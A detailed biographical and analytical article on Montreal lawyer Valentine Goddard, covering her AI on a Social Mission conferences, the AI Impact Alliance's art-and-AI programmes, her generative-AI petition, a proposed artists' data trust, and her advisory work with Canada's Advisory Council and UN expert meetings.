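# Valentine Goddard: Montreal lawyer, mediator and founder of the AI Impact Alliance

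## From law and mediation to a conference on AI in 2018

Valentine Goddard is a Montreal lawyer, certified mediator and artist who works on the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) and how it should be governed. She founded the AI Impact Alliance, a non-profit organisation, in 2017, and has been a member of Canada's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, which advises the federal government. She came to the subject from law and community work rather than computing, and entered AI policy through AI on a Social Mission, a conference she organised in Montreal in January 2018 to bring non-profits and community groups together with AI researchers. Her career is of interest mainly as an example of someone from outside the technical field seeking a say, for herself and other outsiders, in how governments handle AI.

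### Legal and community work

The fullest account of her work before 2018 is a short biography published by the Thrival Festival, an innovation and music festival in Pittsburgh. It describes her as a member of the Quebec Bar, the professional order of the province's lawyers, who has practised refugee, labour, social and administrative law. Clients in these fields are often individuals dealing with the state or an employer, such as asylum seekers, workers in a labour dispute or families contesting a benefits decision. She also lobbied for access to justice, which means making courts and legal help affordable and usable for people who otherwise go without them, and taught comparative law in Japan.

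Goddard's biographies describe her as a certified mediator but don't name the certifying body or the kind of dispute she handles. A mediator is a neutral person who helps the parties to a dispute reach their own settlement but, unlike a judge or an arbitrator, cannot impose one. The biographies also credit her with cultural mediation, a different activity that uses art and culture to bring people into contact with each other or with a public question. An example would be a theatre workshop in which newcomers act out their dealings with a landlord. According to the Thrival Festival biography, Goddard "initiated and funded" projects of this kind to teach people about human rights. In *Valentine Goddard*, her later profile on the documentary filmmakers' site The D-Word, she repeats this and adds that she has run such projects throughout her career.

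These texts name no employer, university, case or project, and the only clue to dates is the author's note to an article she wrote in February 2018 for Policy Options, the magazine of a Canadian policy institute. According to the note, she had "over 20 years of experience in community development", which would mean she began that work by early 1998. AMLD's *Valentine Goddard*, a speaker's page from the Applied Machine Learning Days conference in Switzerland, lists the same legal fields and teaching in Japan, but in nearly the same words as the Thrival text, so the two count as one source. The account of her legal, mediation and teaching career before 2018 therefore rests on her own biographies. More recent ones, such as Startupfest's *Valentine Goddard*, still call her a "lawyer, certified mediator, and artist" but don't mention her fields of practice or Japan.

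### Montreal around 2017

Goddard was based in Montreal, one of Canada's three main centres of AI research, along with Edmonton and the Toronto-Waterloo area. The city's best-known researcher was Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a pioneer of deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data. Bengio was scientific director of both MILA, which ISPAG (2018) called the largest academic research group on deep learning, and IVADO, an institute for putting data to use. DeepMind, the AI company affiliated with Google, had a laboratory in the city led by Doina Precup, a computer scientist at McGill University.

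Montreal's researchers were also publicly discussing the risks of AI. At a conference in the city in late 2017, Precup explained that an algorithm given data biased by sex, race or income will produce a biased model, a remark reprinted in McGill University's *Montreal conference addresses problematic artificial intelligence issues* (2017). On 2 November 2017, the Université de Montréal held a forum that produced the first draft of the Montréal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI, according to The Conversation's *The Montreal Declaration*. CFJC Today's *Montreal seeks to be world leader in responsible artificial intelligence research* reports that computer scientists and lawyers met every two weeks to debate questions such as whether a court should let an algorithm help decide who gets parole.

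People in Montreal were already discussing AI ethics when Goddard became involved, but the existing events drew mostly on universities and the professions. She invited different people because she wanted civil society to take part, meaning the non-profits, community groups and associations that belong neither to government nor to business. In the Policy Options article, she wrote that she hoped to reach citizens through the organisations that represent them.

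### The first AI on a Social Mission

IVADO's event page, *AI on a Social Mission*, lists a single day, 25 January 2018, from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., with tickets from $40 to $400. A month later, Goddard wrote that the conference had lasted two days. The second day was probably 26 January. The Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* lists a presentation of the draft declaration on that date at an event called "AI in social work", which could easily be a translation of the conference's French name, *IA en mission sociale*, found in podcast notes from the Scottish AI Alliance.

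Goddard says the conference sold out, with approximately 200 participants, including researchers in AI, data science, ethics and social innovation, as well as 50 non-profits. These are an organiser's figures, but they are plausible. Bengio gave the keynote, in which he called AI "both a hope and a danger" and warned that it could widen the gap between rich and poor and threaten democracy. His standing as a scientist must have helped to fill the room, since the event was new and run by someone from outside the field. He was still on the programme for the fifth edition in 2022. AI Impact Alliance's *5th edition Program Overview* describes the conference's beginnings as a Montreal "grassroot meet up".

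Start-ups and non-profits presented tools meant to save lives, make mental health information easier to find, and adapt teaching to each pupil. Panels discussed open data, how non-profits handle data, access to AI, and its effect on human rights. Participants from different professions then met in small groups to imagine how they would like AI to enter society and what that would require. In *What we do*, the AI Impact Alliance now dates its work with artists to this first programme. IVADO's announcement lists social scientists, ethicists, jurists and funding experts on the panels but no artists. However, it also refers readers to a fuller programme elsewhere, so the alliance's claim may well be right.

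### What came out of the discussion groups

Goddard's article is the main record of what the groups proposed. She did not report how many groups met or whether anyone voted, and words such as "consensus" are hers. She also mixed what participants wanted with her own views. She attributed the oversight body, the certificate, wider access to data, the fiscal incentives and the Social Impact Index to participants. The passages on legal reform and privacy appear under the same heading of recommendations, but she wrote them in her own voice and did not mention participants.

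Goddard reported wide support for an independent public body to oversee AI. Its experts would audit systems that might one day decide whether a citizen gets a public service. It would also hear complaints, look for recurring problems and make recommendations. Participants had several models in mind, including an ombudsman, an auditing bureau and something like a financial market authority. The choice matters more than the article suggests, because an ombudsman typically investigates and recommends, while a financial regulator can license firms, fine them and bar them from the market. The duties Goddard listed are closer to an ombudsman's, but a serious audit needs the power to make a company hand over its code and data, and she did not mention such a power.

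The groups "pushed strongly", in her words, for an "Ethical AI" certificate covering any application, tool or platform that uses AI. Many of them pointed to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes standards that separate firms then check companies against, usually at the company's expense. Goddard wanted the AI version to be well funded and quick, with a fast track for some categories on grounds of public good and safety. She did not say where the funds would come from. Charging applicants would make certifiers depend on the goodwill of the firms they inspect, while the bill for public funding would grow with every new app. It is also unclear what an inspector would measure, or how long a certificate would stay valid for software that is retrained every few months. The fast track seems odd, since a product that affects safety would seem to need a slower review,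 but perhaps she meant only that such products should go to the front of the queue.

Participants wanted the public and researchers to be able to access and use data, and some suggested entrusting it to a public body that would maintain it and keep it available. Non-profits were to get tools and training to analyse their own data, which would help them build what Goddard called data co-ops, one for each sector. A data co-op is a data-sharing platform for organisations, owned by the communities it serves. Food banks in one city, for instance, might pool their records to see which districts none of them reaches. A single food bank could not see this from its own records or afford an analyst. But the people in those records are often in difficulty, and some, such as asylum seekers or women in shelters, have good reason to fear a leak. Goddard deferred the questions of who would pay to set up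 a co-op and whether these people would own a share of it or only the organisations would.

More access also conflicts with more privacy, which Goddard addressed in her own part of the article. She called for a review of the law, which she said should protect citizens' control over their data, the right to privacy, freedom from psychological manipulation, and a right to explanation and appeal where "prescriptive and predictive algorithms" touch human rights. A predictive algorithm might estimate whether a tenant will fall behind on the rent, and a prescriptive one would recommend what to do about it. A rejected tenant could demand the reasons under a right to explanation and have someone else review the case under a right of appeal. Administrative lawyers deal with both every day when public agencies turn people down, so the passage may reflect Goddard's old practice. Even the builders of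 a deep learning system may be unable to give the reasons for its decisions, and Goddard had herself cited the complexity of these programs as an argument for an oversight body. On consent, she asked whether a government may share everyone's health data automatically because public health would benefit, but she did not answer the question.

The remaining proposals concerned money. One was a tax break for collaboration across sectors, modelled on the tax relief companies get for research and development. Most non-profits pay no income tax, so the break would reward the company in a partnership but do little for the charity unless the government paid it out as cash. Another was a tax on profitable uses of data, which would fund public services and AI research for the public good. A tax office would have to decide how much of a retailer's profit comes from its customer data and how much from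 its shops, which balance sheets don't show.

Participants also supported a Social Impact Index, a rating of what a company contributes to society, for the use of investors and public funders. Its raw material would be social return on investment, a method that puts a money value on social results and divides it by the cost:

$$\text{SROI} = \frac{\text{money value of the social results}}{\text{money invested}}$$

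Suppose a job-training scheme costs $100,000 and an evaluator values the results at $300,000, giving a ratio of 3. Another evaluator might get 1.5 for the same scheme by placing a lower value on a year of steady work or assuming that half the trainees would have found jobs anyway. An index built on such ratios would depend on these choices, and the article doesn't identify who would make them. Goddard then suggested that governments could use algorithms to determine whether a company rates highly and whether it should receive public money. That would be an automated decision about access to a public benefit, the kind of system that participants wanted independent experts to audit.

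Over a couple of days of discussion, people who had mostly just met drew up a list of institutions worth having and left the budgets and legal powers to others. It would be unfair to judge the list as a policy programme, but it is fairly concrete for early 2018, when others in the city were drafting principles.

### Her own case

Apart from the proposals, Goddard herself argued that AI had to leave "the academic milieu" and reach the community. She argued that citizens needed to understand how AI works before they could feel reassured about it. Civil society therefore needed the means to teach them and to hold an open debate on which values should go into laws and, eventually, into the machines. She thought Canada's concentration of researchers gave it a chance to lead the world in AI if it developed the technology ethically and made it accessible to everyone. In a 2020 interview, she was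 still urging that AI be put in the hands of organisations already working for their communities (Gatewood, *AI for Good*, 2021).

Her case depends on the idea that such organisations can speak for the citizens they serve. Often they can, since a tenants' association, for example, knows things about tenants that surveys miss. But the organisations in the room had chosen to come and had bought tickets, and an association that helps people does not always share their opinions. The team behind the Montréal Declaration consulted citizens directly. It launched its consultation in February 2018, a few weeks after Goddard's conference, according to a witness's testimony to a parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca. From March it held "citizen cafés" in public libraries around Montreal and in Quebec City, and in April it held a discussion at Haïti House. This approach was also biased,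 because it reached only people with the free time to attend, and they were less likely than a non-profit's staff to know how a benefits office routinely treats applicants.

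## The AI Impact Alliance and its work with artists

Goddard founded the AI Impact Alliance in 2017. At first it served non-profits like those she invited to her conference in 2018. In 2019 she began running workshops for artists under its name, and artists have since become its main focus. It is a small organisation that depends on arts grants, ticket sales and membership fees. Its output is mostly workshops, talks, modest fellowships and Goddard's own artworks.

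### Purpose and money

Goddard's early biography for AMLD describes the alliance's aims as "empowering civil society organizations with machine learning" and pushing policy towards an ethical and sustainable use of AI. Her D-Word profile also mentions workshops and training that helped organisations find uses for their data and plan for the risks. A later biography for the MUTEK Forum, a digital arts conference in Montreal, links the alliance to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The AI Impact Alliance now says that it "co-designs responsible AI with artists and cultural workers" and that its mission is to get artists into discussions of AI governance, in Canada and abroad.

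The alliance originally offered charities something they could use whether or not any law changed. It now advocates for artists, a profession with its own interests. Much of the change is due to generative AI, which produces text, images or music on request, because artists have objected to it over consent and pay. But Goddard turned to artists before these tools were widely used, when she argued that artists could help everyone else understand AI.

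The Canada Council for the Arts, the federal arts funder, has supported the alliance's work with artists since 2019. In October 2020 the Montreal Arts Council backed its online platform, and that November the third AI on a Social Mission conference, with tickets from $25 to $500, raised another $15,000 for it. In *The Art + AI Platform*, the alliance especially thanks Microsoft and Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's research laboratory, for this money. Membership of the alliance costs $10 for an artist, up to $5,000 for a research laboratory and up to $10,000 for an "ambassador". In late 2023 Goddard wrote of "very small" budgets and tight deadlines in the field.

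The corporate support is in tension with some of her later positions. In *The Art-Laws Grants*, its 2024 call for artists, the alliance promises a process independent "from the influence of Big Tech". A year earlier, Goddard had written to AI research institutes and complained that at least one of them set no limits on who could get funding or make policy recommendations. One could ask whether the alliance sets such limits itself. However, the thanks to Microsoft date from 2020, and nothing suggests that the company influenced the programme.

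### Art Impact AI

Art Impact AI began in 2019 as a workshop tour that the alliance ran with UKAI Projects, which supports people working outside established arts institutions. Cooper (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Arts*, announced the Fredericton stop for New Brunswick's arts board. It was a free, day-long session on 16 September for at most 20 people, who needed no technical knowledge. Goddard led it in French, and Jerrold McGrath, who had run leadership workshops at the Banff Centre, led it in English.

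According to Global News' *Country-wide workshops teach artists about artificial intelligence* (2019), the tour was to reach every province and territory. The organisers explained what AI could do in art and elsewhere, and asked the artists for recommendations on problems such as surveillance and privacy. The alliance says over 250 artists attended. One workshop in each of the 13 provinces and territories, each with Fredericton's limit of 20, would have room for 260, so the figure is plausible only if nearly every place was filled or some workshops were larger. The organisers had scheduled the last workshop for Montreal in April 2020, just after the pandemic closed venues across the country, so it may have moved online or not happened.

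McGrath told Global News that if artists stayed out of the subject, "a lot of voices won't be heard" that might make AI more ethical and humane. Goddard said art could help shape policy by informing the public discussion. The AI Impact Alliance later expanded the argument, writing that artists can help citizens understand how algorithms work and draw a wider public into discussing issues such as gender bias and racial profiling. It argued that the resulting policies would be better informed and more legitimate.

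The first half of this is easy to accept. A play can show how a false face recognition match affects the person the police stop, probably better than a government report can. But a legislator can't learn from the play what error rate to allow or who should check it. Artists also have less of a claim to represent anyone than the non-profits at Goddard's first conference, since a playwright has no members to answer to. The argument better supports giving artists a part in public education than giving them a special say over the rules.

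Goddard wrote up the programme in the *Art Impact AI Report*. The alliance credits the programme with "leading to UN policies highlighting the role of art in digital governance", and Goddard's biographies for the MUTEK Forum and Startupfest also credit it with the adoption of international policies. None of these sources gives a policy's title or date, or names a UN body. The alliance makes the same claim in *The Art + AI Platform* and invites readers to write in for links.

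The claim may have some basis. Goddard has belonged to UN expert groups on digital technology, where she could have put forward the report's recommendations, and a paper from such a group may well mention the arts. But an expert paper is only advice unless governments or a UN body adopt it as policy. To show that the workshops influenced policy, the alliance would need an adopted text that cites the report or at least uses recognisable wording from it. It has published neither the title of such a text nor a quotation from one, so the claim is unproven.

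### Later conferences, the platform and the fellowships

The organisers planned to present the workshops' findings at AI on a Social Mission, which the alliance has held five times. The third edition, on 18 and 19 November 2020, was also the fundraiser for the Art + AI Platform. The platform was to combine a residency for artists and scientists with a web application, part virtual gallery and part magazine, where visitors could view works, comment and get replies. The Applied Perception Lab at Concordia University in Montreal helped with its early development. The alliance reports that the application reached a beta version but doesn't mention a public launch.

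The alliance also lists residencies and "Art and AI Fellowships", with four prizes awarded in 2021. It doesn't name the winners or their works, so it is unclear what the fellowships produced.

### Her artworks and the Mozilla award

Goddard's own art from this period uses generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator in which one network makes pictures and another classifies them as real or generated. She fed the system text and studied the biases in the pictures it produced. The alliance's list of interactive works also includes *Ma Mer*, a documentary she co-directed, and *Indigenous Algorithms*, which the alliance describes as "under consultation".

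In March 2023 she won a Creative Media Award from Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser. The awards were worth between US$15,000 and US$30,000 each, according to Mozilla's *Announcing 11 projects exploring AI and responsible design* (2023). Her project, *Pear AI*, used algorithmic art to counter gender, racial and cultural biases in AI. It drew on data from women in more than 40 countries.

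A year later she launched *Algorithmic Frontiers*, an online exhibition of 12 works made with or by AI, which Mozilla counts as part of the same award round. Mozilla's *Algorithmic Frontiers explores the collision of art and algorithms* (2024) also mentions contributors from over 40 countries, so the exhibition probably grew out of *Pear AI*. In February 2020, the contributors had supplied words in response to the prompts "Woman", "Beauty" and "Imperfection". OpenAI had not yet released its image generator DALL-E, so pictures from such tools could hardly have influenced their answers. "Selfie" mixes analogue film with algorithmic variations to explore how AI objectifies women, while "Speak" combines watercolour with AI-generated video on gender inequity.

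For "Peace & Doves", a piece about artists' rights, Goddard trained a generative tool on her own work and then prompted it to produce something in Picasso's style. A tool trained only on her pictures could not imitate Picasso, so it must have learned his style from another source, presumably images its makers had collected earlier.

The exhibition's chatbot raises the same issue. Mozilla describes it as trained on policy documents and artworks that Goddard provided, in contrast to a massive dataset scraped from the web. But Mozilla also calls it a "RAG" (retrieval-augmented generation), in which a program looks up passages in a chosen collection and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. A few documents are far too few to teach a model to write, so the underlying model had almost certainly been trained on a very large body of other people's text.

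### The 2023 petition

In 2023 Goddard also started a petition on Change.org, *Join the Art Impact AI Coalition & Support Artists Voices on the Future of AI*. It called for the representation of artists and for equity in generative AI, and set out eight guidelines.

Reported signature counts differ because they date from different months. In *Vagues de soutien* (2023), an update of 17 June, Goddard expected 1,400 signatures by the end of the day, about 300 of them gained after Illustration Québec and a regional arts body shared the appeal. The "over 1000" in her MUTEK biography is consistent with the count that summer. In *Generative AI in Arts*, a notice from late 2023, the alliance reported "almost 2000", and *Creative Economy*, a topic page on Change.org, shows a final count of 2,075. The biography calls the signatories a coalition of "artists and experts", but signing an online petition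 takes little time and doesn't require an artistic career or expertise.

Goddard asked the Advisory Council, of which she was a member, to put the petition on the agenda of its next meeting, and reported that it had agreed. She also wrote about it to the Canada Council and to the branches of CARFAC, which represents visual artists. In a later update, she announced August meetings with SODEC, Quebec's funding agency for cultural businesses, and with the province's innovation council.

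The alliance says the petition "resulted in a significant number of large-scale consultations" on generative AI, but doesn't name them. The most likely candidate is the copyright consultation by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that runs the Advisory Council. Khan (2025) reports in *Feds release report on stakeholder concerns regarding copyright and generative AI policies* that the consultation ran from 12 October 2023 to 15 January 2024. It opened four months after the council agreed to discuss the petition, which is consistent with the alliance's claim.

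ISED would very likely have held its 2023 copyright consultation without Goddard's petition, though the petition may have added to the pressure, particularly through the Advisory Council. ISED's *Consultation on Copyright in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) revisits questions from a 2021 consultation that drew 38 submissions on AI. A parliamentary committee had heard very similar arguments in 2018 and 2019. As examples of creators' concerns, the department cites a letter that more than 10,000 authors signed for the Authors Guild, an American writers' association, along with the Human Artistry Campaign and Canadian press reports about illustrators. It doesn't include Goddard's petition among these examples.

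There is better evidence that the alliance made a smaller contribution by helping artists take part. In *Generative AI in Arts*, an update dated 27 November 2023, Goddard reminded signatories of the deadline, then 4 December, and pointed them to a guide from the Cultural Policy Hub at OCAD, a Toronto art and design university. She had joined the hub as an affiliate and contributed to the discussions behind the guide. Other groups were doing similar work. CARFAC's *Consultation on Copyright in the Age of Generative AI* presents briefs from CARFAC and its Quebec counterpart, RAAV, based partly on survey responses from more than 220 artists.

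By January 2024, Goddard's argument had become one about property. In an update that month, Goddard (2024) wrote of stealing from artists "to profit a handful" and quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who accused OpenAI of in effect asking Britain's House of Lords to waive copyright for its benefit. Technology companies and some scholars had argued to ISED in 2021 that training should need no permission, because it extracts patterns from works without exploiting their creative expression. They added that if developers could train only on works old enough to be out of copyright, their systems would absorb outdated attitudes and become more biased.

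The second point is harder for Goddard because much of her own art is about bias. A model trained only on books published before 1930 would presumably be more biased about women than the models she criticises. To reduce bias while respecting consent, she needs a way for living artists to make recent work available on terms they accept.

### The Resource Cluster

The alliance's next programme took up this problem, among others. On 25 April 2024, Goddard declared the petition a victory and told signatories about a new AI, Art, Law and Society Resource Cluster, supported by the Canada Council. AI Impact Alliance's *Art, AI, Law & Society Resource Cluster* (2024), a press release of 8 May, included endorsements from CARFAC Ontario, which joined as a member, and from Yoshua Bengio, the keynote speaker at Goddard's first conference. Bengio said he supported the cluster because art helps people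 reflect together on the choices that AI will force on them.

The cluster's main activity was the Art-Laws programme, which gave three artists $5,000 each for about six months of work. The alliance selected them in November 2024. They needed no experience with AI, but had to spend about 25 hours in workshops with specialists in law, data and other fields. AI Impact Alliance's *Art-Laws 2025 Exhibit & Insights* (2025) introduces all three. Quelemia Sparrow, a Musqueam playwright and actor, studied AI in Indigenous storytelling and who controls the data and cultural property involved. Natacha Clitandre, a visual artist, explored how AI reshapes physical and digital spaces. Eija Loponen-Stephenson asked what happens to authorship and the value of abstract expressionist painting once a machine can produce something similar.

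Alongside the grants, the alliance organised online symposia and talks. AI Impact Alliance's *Events* lists a symposium on gender and culture in November 2024, a review of AI in visual storytelling in December and a symposium on AI's environmental costs in January 2025. Its *Knowledge Sharing* lists lawyers, anthropologists and a computer scientist among the November speakers. The grantees presented their work on 27 March 2025, the latest date on the events list. At that event, the alliance promoted "creativism", its term for the deliberate use of art as activism, legal inquiry and economic criticism to influence AI governance. It promised to follow up with observations, questions and "possibly some recommendations". The Canada Council's funding was for one year, and the alliance hoped for further rounds.

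### How an artists' data trust would work

The cluster's most concrete idea is to combine retrieval-augmented generation with data trusts. In a data trust, trustees manage data or works on behalf of the people they come from. The alliance planned to study whether the combination could counter bias, protect consent and share profits with artists. It has not published a detailed design, but an invented example shows how the combination might work.

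Suppose 100 poets place their poems in a trust. Each poet decides which uses to allow, and the trustees negotiate with a publisher that wants to build an assistant for teachers. A teacher asks for a lesson on winter in the Gaspé. The software turns the question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, compares this with similar lists for the poems, and picks the three closest matches whose authors allow classroom use. It passes them to a language model, which writes a lesson that quotes the poems and names the poets. The trust records the three uses and bills the publisher. A poet's income would be:

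$$\text{payment} = n \times p \times (1 - c)$$

Here *n* is the number of times the system uses the poet's work, *p* the price per use and *c* the share the trust keeps for its costs. At 10 cents per use and a 20% share for the trust, a poet whose work is used 1,500 times in a year earns $120. If all 100 poets' work were used that often, the publisher would pay $15,000, of which $3,000 would have to cover the trust's lawyers, software and accounts. The scheme would need far more use or much higher prices to give anyone a living, though the poets would at least get credit and some control.

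Consent works well at the retrieval stage, because a poet who changes her mind can have her poems removed from the collection, and the assistant will stop finding them. Including more women or Indigenous writers in the collection would also change what teachers see, which is a modest remedy for bias. But the model would still write the lesson around the poems with whatever assumptions it picked up in training.

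The trust does nothing about that training. The model may have learned to write partly from the same poets' books, without permission or payment, and removing a poem from the collection doesn't remove it from the model. Anyone can still ask for a poem in a poet's style without going through the trust, which would not record the use or charge for it. Payment for past training would have to come from a court case, a settlement or a new law. The trustees could instead license works for training, but a few thousand poems are far too few to train a language model from scratch. Licensing is more realistic for a narrow task with a dedicated dataset. The alliance invited Jennifer Ding, who looks after a choral dataset created for an exhibition at the Serpentine gallery in London, to the March symposium.

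The trust's bargaining position would also depend on copyright law. ISED was uncertain whether either of two existing exceptions, one for research and one for temporary technical copies, allowed developers to copy protected works for training. Creative industries opposed a new exception partly because it could undermine the licensing market before it developed. With a broad exception, the publisher could train a model on the poems for free, although it would probably still need permission to show whole poems to teachers. ISED's report on the consultation, published in February 2025, found sharply divided views. According to the department's consultation page, the government was still considering what to do.

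## Advisory and speaking work in Canada and abroad

Goddard has advised public bodies mainly as a member of Canada's Advisory Council and as a participant in expert meetings at the United Nations. Official records show that she had access to both but include little of what she argued there. Her policy views are clearer in a brief on women, natural resources and AI that she published with seven co-authors in 2023.

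### The Advisory Council's rules

According to ISED's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the minister of innovation appoints the council's members from industry, civil society and academia. Individual members serve unpaid for two-year terms, renewable once, while others sit on the council because of the post they hold. These current terms may differ from those in force when Goddard served.

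The council has no decision-making power. ISED helps the co-chairs draw up the agenda, writes the meeting summaries and must approve any council report before publication.

Individual members must also give their own views, not those of their organisations, and may not use their position to benefit themselves or their organisations. Personal and organisational views are hard to separate for someone who runs a small non-profit and largely sets its opinions. When Goddard asked the council to discuss her 2023 petition, for example, these rules would have let her argue for artists' rights in general but not speak for the alliance.

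### When she was a member

Goddard was not one of the council's 15 founding members, whom the Government of Canada (2019) announced on 14 May 2019. Most were professors or executives. Yoshua Bengio and Foteini Agrafioti, chief science officer of the Royal Bank of Canada, co-chaired the council. One of its first tasks was to set up a working group on commercialising Canadian AI.

The government renewed the council in November 2021. Goddard was a member by June 2023, when she made her request about the petition, and her undated speaker biographies for the MUTEK Forum and Startupfest also describe her as a member. The government announced a new line-up on 6 March 2025 in ISED's *Le gouvernement annonce le remaniement du Conseil consultatif en matière d'intelligence artificielle* (2025). As of August 2026, ISED's *Member biographies* did not list her.

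She probably served from 2021 to 2023, but she could have joined later or stayed longer. If she joined at the 2021 renewal, her first two years would have ended in November 2023. At the meeting on 24 November 2023, the deputy minister, Simon Kennedy, thanked members for their work "throughout the term", and ISED's next published summary is from June 2025.

The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that the 2025 changes gave the council "a stronger industry focus". The new members included executives from the AI companies Cohere and AltaML, the retailer Canadian Tire and the consulting firm CGI. None of the 11 members on ISED's 2026 list works for an arts organisation. Five, including both co-chairs, work for companies, five work for AI institutes or the research body CIFAR, and Natiea Vinson heads the First Nations Technology Council.

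In September 2025 the government also launched a temporary task force to advise on a new AI strategy, which the government published in June 2026 as *AI for All*. On 2 October 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise on carrying out the strategy. ISED says the new council adds to the Advisory Council rather than replacing it, though both now advise on getting more organisations to use AI.

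### What the council discussed in 2022 and 2023

ISED's *Meeting summaries* covers nine meetings in 2022 and 2023. The department doesn't name the members who made each comment, so readers can't tell which views were Goddard's. The four meetings in 2022 lasted 90 minutes each, six hours in total. That would be 24 minutes per member for the year if divided equally among the council's original 15 members, before subtracting time for officials' presentations.

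Much of the discussion concerned the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, and it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. At a meeting in May 2022, members suggested certification standards and licences for the firms that certify AI systems. They also wanted auditors to be able to see a system's code. Participants in Goddard's 2018 conference had asked for something similar. However, the government introduced the bill only three weeks after the May meeting, so officials had probably already written most of it.

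In February 2023, members asked whether AIDA would cover harm to groups and the environment. The bill defined harm as physical or psychological injury, damage to property or economic loss, in each case to an individual. For example, a seafood company might use an algorithm to decide where to buy fish, and the algorithm might drop a village because it has poor data on the catch there. Each fisher's lost income would count as harm under the bill, but the decline of the village, as the harbour closes and young people leave, would not. ISED replied that it was considering the issue.

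Members also asked why AIDA did not require companies to explain algorithmic decisions when the privacy law in the same bill did. Some worried that investors would hold back during the two years or more before the first regulations took effect. In April 2023, soon after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, members urged the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, to speed up regulation. They proposed watermarking, which marks content as made by AI, and taxes on systems that replace people. But they reported complaints from start-ups that AIDA would make even small experiments expensive. These comments show that members wanted quick action but disagreed on how strict it should be.

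The council also discussed a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI, meant to set some limits until AIDA passed. At the meeting on 22 September 2023, members asked what incentive companies had to follow the code and how anyone would measure its success. They also objected to treating unfairness only as a problem of data, because a model's design can be unfair too. ISED had already collected members' comments on an earlier version, but the government published the code five days after the meeting, which left little time for more changes.

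The council also regularly discussed public awareness of AI. In 2023, its working group on the subject proposed information campaigns, more citizen involvement in important policies, and funding for AI projects, especially in rural areas. The council supported all three proposals. That November, it also approved a report on the group's discussions with Indigenous people. This work was close to Goddard's own, but ISED's *Public Awareness Working Group* does not list her as a member.

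The summaries don't mention her petition. At its first meeting after her request, on 29 June 2023, the council discussed public servants' use of generative AI and the working group's proposals. The summaries of that meeting and the next two don't mention artists or copyright either. They are short, and ISED may have left out a brief exchange. Still, the lack of any mention makes it less likely that the petition led, through the council, to the copyright consultation of October 2023.

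### The "United Nations expert"

Goddard's biographies for MUTEK and Startupfest call her a "United Nations expert on AI policy and governance". Her D-Word profile says that she belongs to two UN expert groups, whose names match two meetings organised by the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA). At such meetings, specialists spend a few days discussing a subject and advising UN staff. This is a much smaller role than a UN mandate, such as those held by the independent investigators whom the Human Rights Council appoints and journalists often call "UN experts".

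The first was probably a meeting in New York on 6 and 7 December 2018 about public institutions and new technologies. It appears in *Participation in the Expert Group Meeting (EGM)*, a notice from UNPOG, a UN office that works on public governance. The meeting's title is almost identical to the name of the group in Goddard's profile, but the notice doesn't mention her.

Her part in the second meeting is better documented. The meeting, on digital technology and social development, took place online from 4 to 7 August 2020 with more than 80 experts. UNDESA's *Socially just transition towards sustainable development* lists a contribution by Goddard with recommendations on making AI "a tool for social development". The organisers wanted the meeting to inform a report by the UN Secretary-General to the Commission for Social Development, where member states discuss social policy.

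According to Goddard's profile, her Art Impact AI report led to her work with UN DESA and to policy recommendations on the importance of the arts in digital governance. The UN Secretary-General's report, *Socially just transition towards sustainable development* (2020), gives this little support. Its part on digital governance mentions the arts once, in a proposal for fellowships that would bring people from science, technology, engineering, the arts and mathematics into policymaking. Deborah Stine, another contributor to the August meeting, had submitted a proposal for such a programme, so the idea more likely came from her.

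The same part of the report recommends involving a wide range of people in writing laws on digital technology. Goddard had argued for this since 2018, but so had many others, and the recommendation would be hard to credit to any one of 80 participants. Her profile may instead refer to the experts' own recommendations, which were only advice to the Secretary-General.

The alliance says Goddard has also travelled to Chile, Singapore, Brazil and Boston for the Canadian government. Ordinary council duties would not have required these trips, because the council meets by videoconference.

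### Women, natural resources and data

The alliance held a workshop on gender equality and the environment at its fifth AI on a Social Mission conference, on 16 November 2022. Goddard, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2023) turned the discussion into a policy brief, *Gender Equality and the Environment in Digital Economies*, with 11 recommendations. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs worked at the United Nations University's policy research centre, and most of the other authors were at universities in Canada and Kenya. The UN's sustainable development website hosts the brief. The brief addresses "decision makers" in general and does not name a government or agency that should act on its advice.

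The brief is about AI in farming, fishing, energy and mining. Software for these industries needs data on soil, crops, fish stocks and minerals, which makes that data valuable. The brief warns that a few owners could control it, as often happens with land. In many places women grow food on land they don't own. If the data goes to the landowner, these women will have no say over it and earn nothing from it, even when it describes their work.

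The paper's best example is the definition of a farmer. A survey that records one farmer per household will often name the man, even if his wife also farms. If a man and a woman both farm in each of 1,000 households and the survey names the man in 900 of them, it will report that 10% of farmers are women, when the true share is half. A company that relies on this survey will design its tools for men, and investors will fund them on the same assumption. The company could easily overlook another problem the paper describes, the long distances that women in many rural areas travel to use farm tools.

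Some of the brief's figures are unreliable. The brief states that women make up 43% of the agricultural workforce in developing countries, and that this number could increase by 20–30% if women had the same resources as men. In the report it cites, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, 20–30% is the possible increase in yields on women's farms. The correct figure would have supported the brief's argument better, because it shows how much food is lost when women lack land, tools and credit.

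Goddard and her colleagues wanted governments to measure who benefits from AI in these industries. They suggested, for example, recording which crops farmers grow with the help of AI. If farmers mostly used the tools for coffee that men sell, rather than beans that women grow for food, officials would know where to direct support. They also called for working groups across ministries to collect this data and set targets. They proposed that Indigenous communities have their own rules on data, because they expected each group to have different concerns.

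They also recommended data trusts, while acknowledging that these would need new business models. Goddard had examined the idea in a 2022 feasibility study on fisheries data for the Saint Lawrence River. Scientists need fishers' records to estimate stocks, but fishers have good reason to hide from competitors where the fish are. A trust could collect each boat's records and give the scientists only totals for each zone. It would have a stronger bargaining position than the artists' trust that the alliance later proposed, because AI companies can copy pictures and poems from the web but not fishers' private logbooks.

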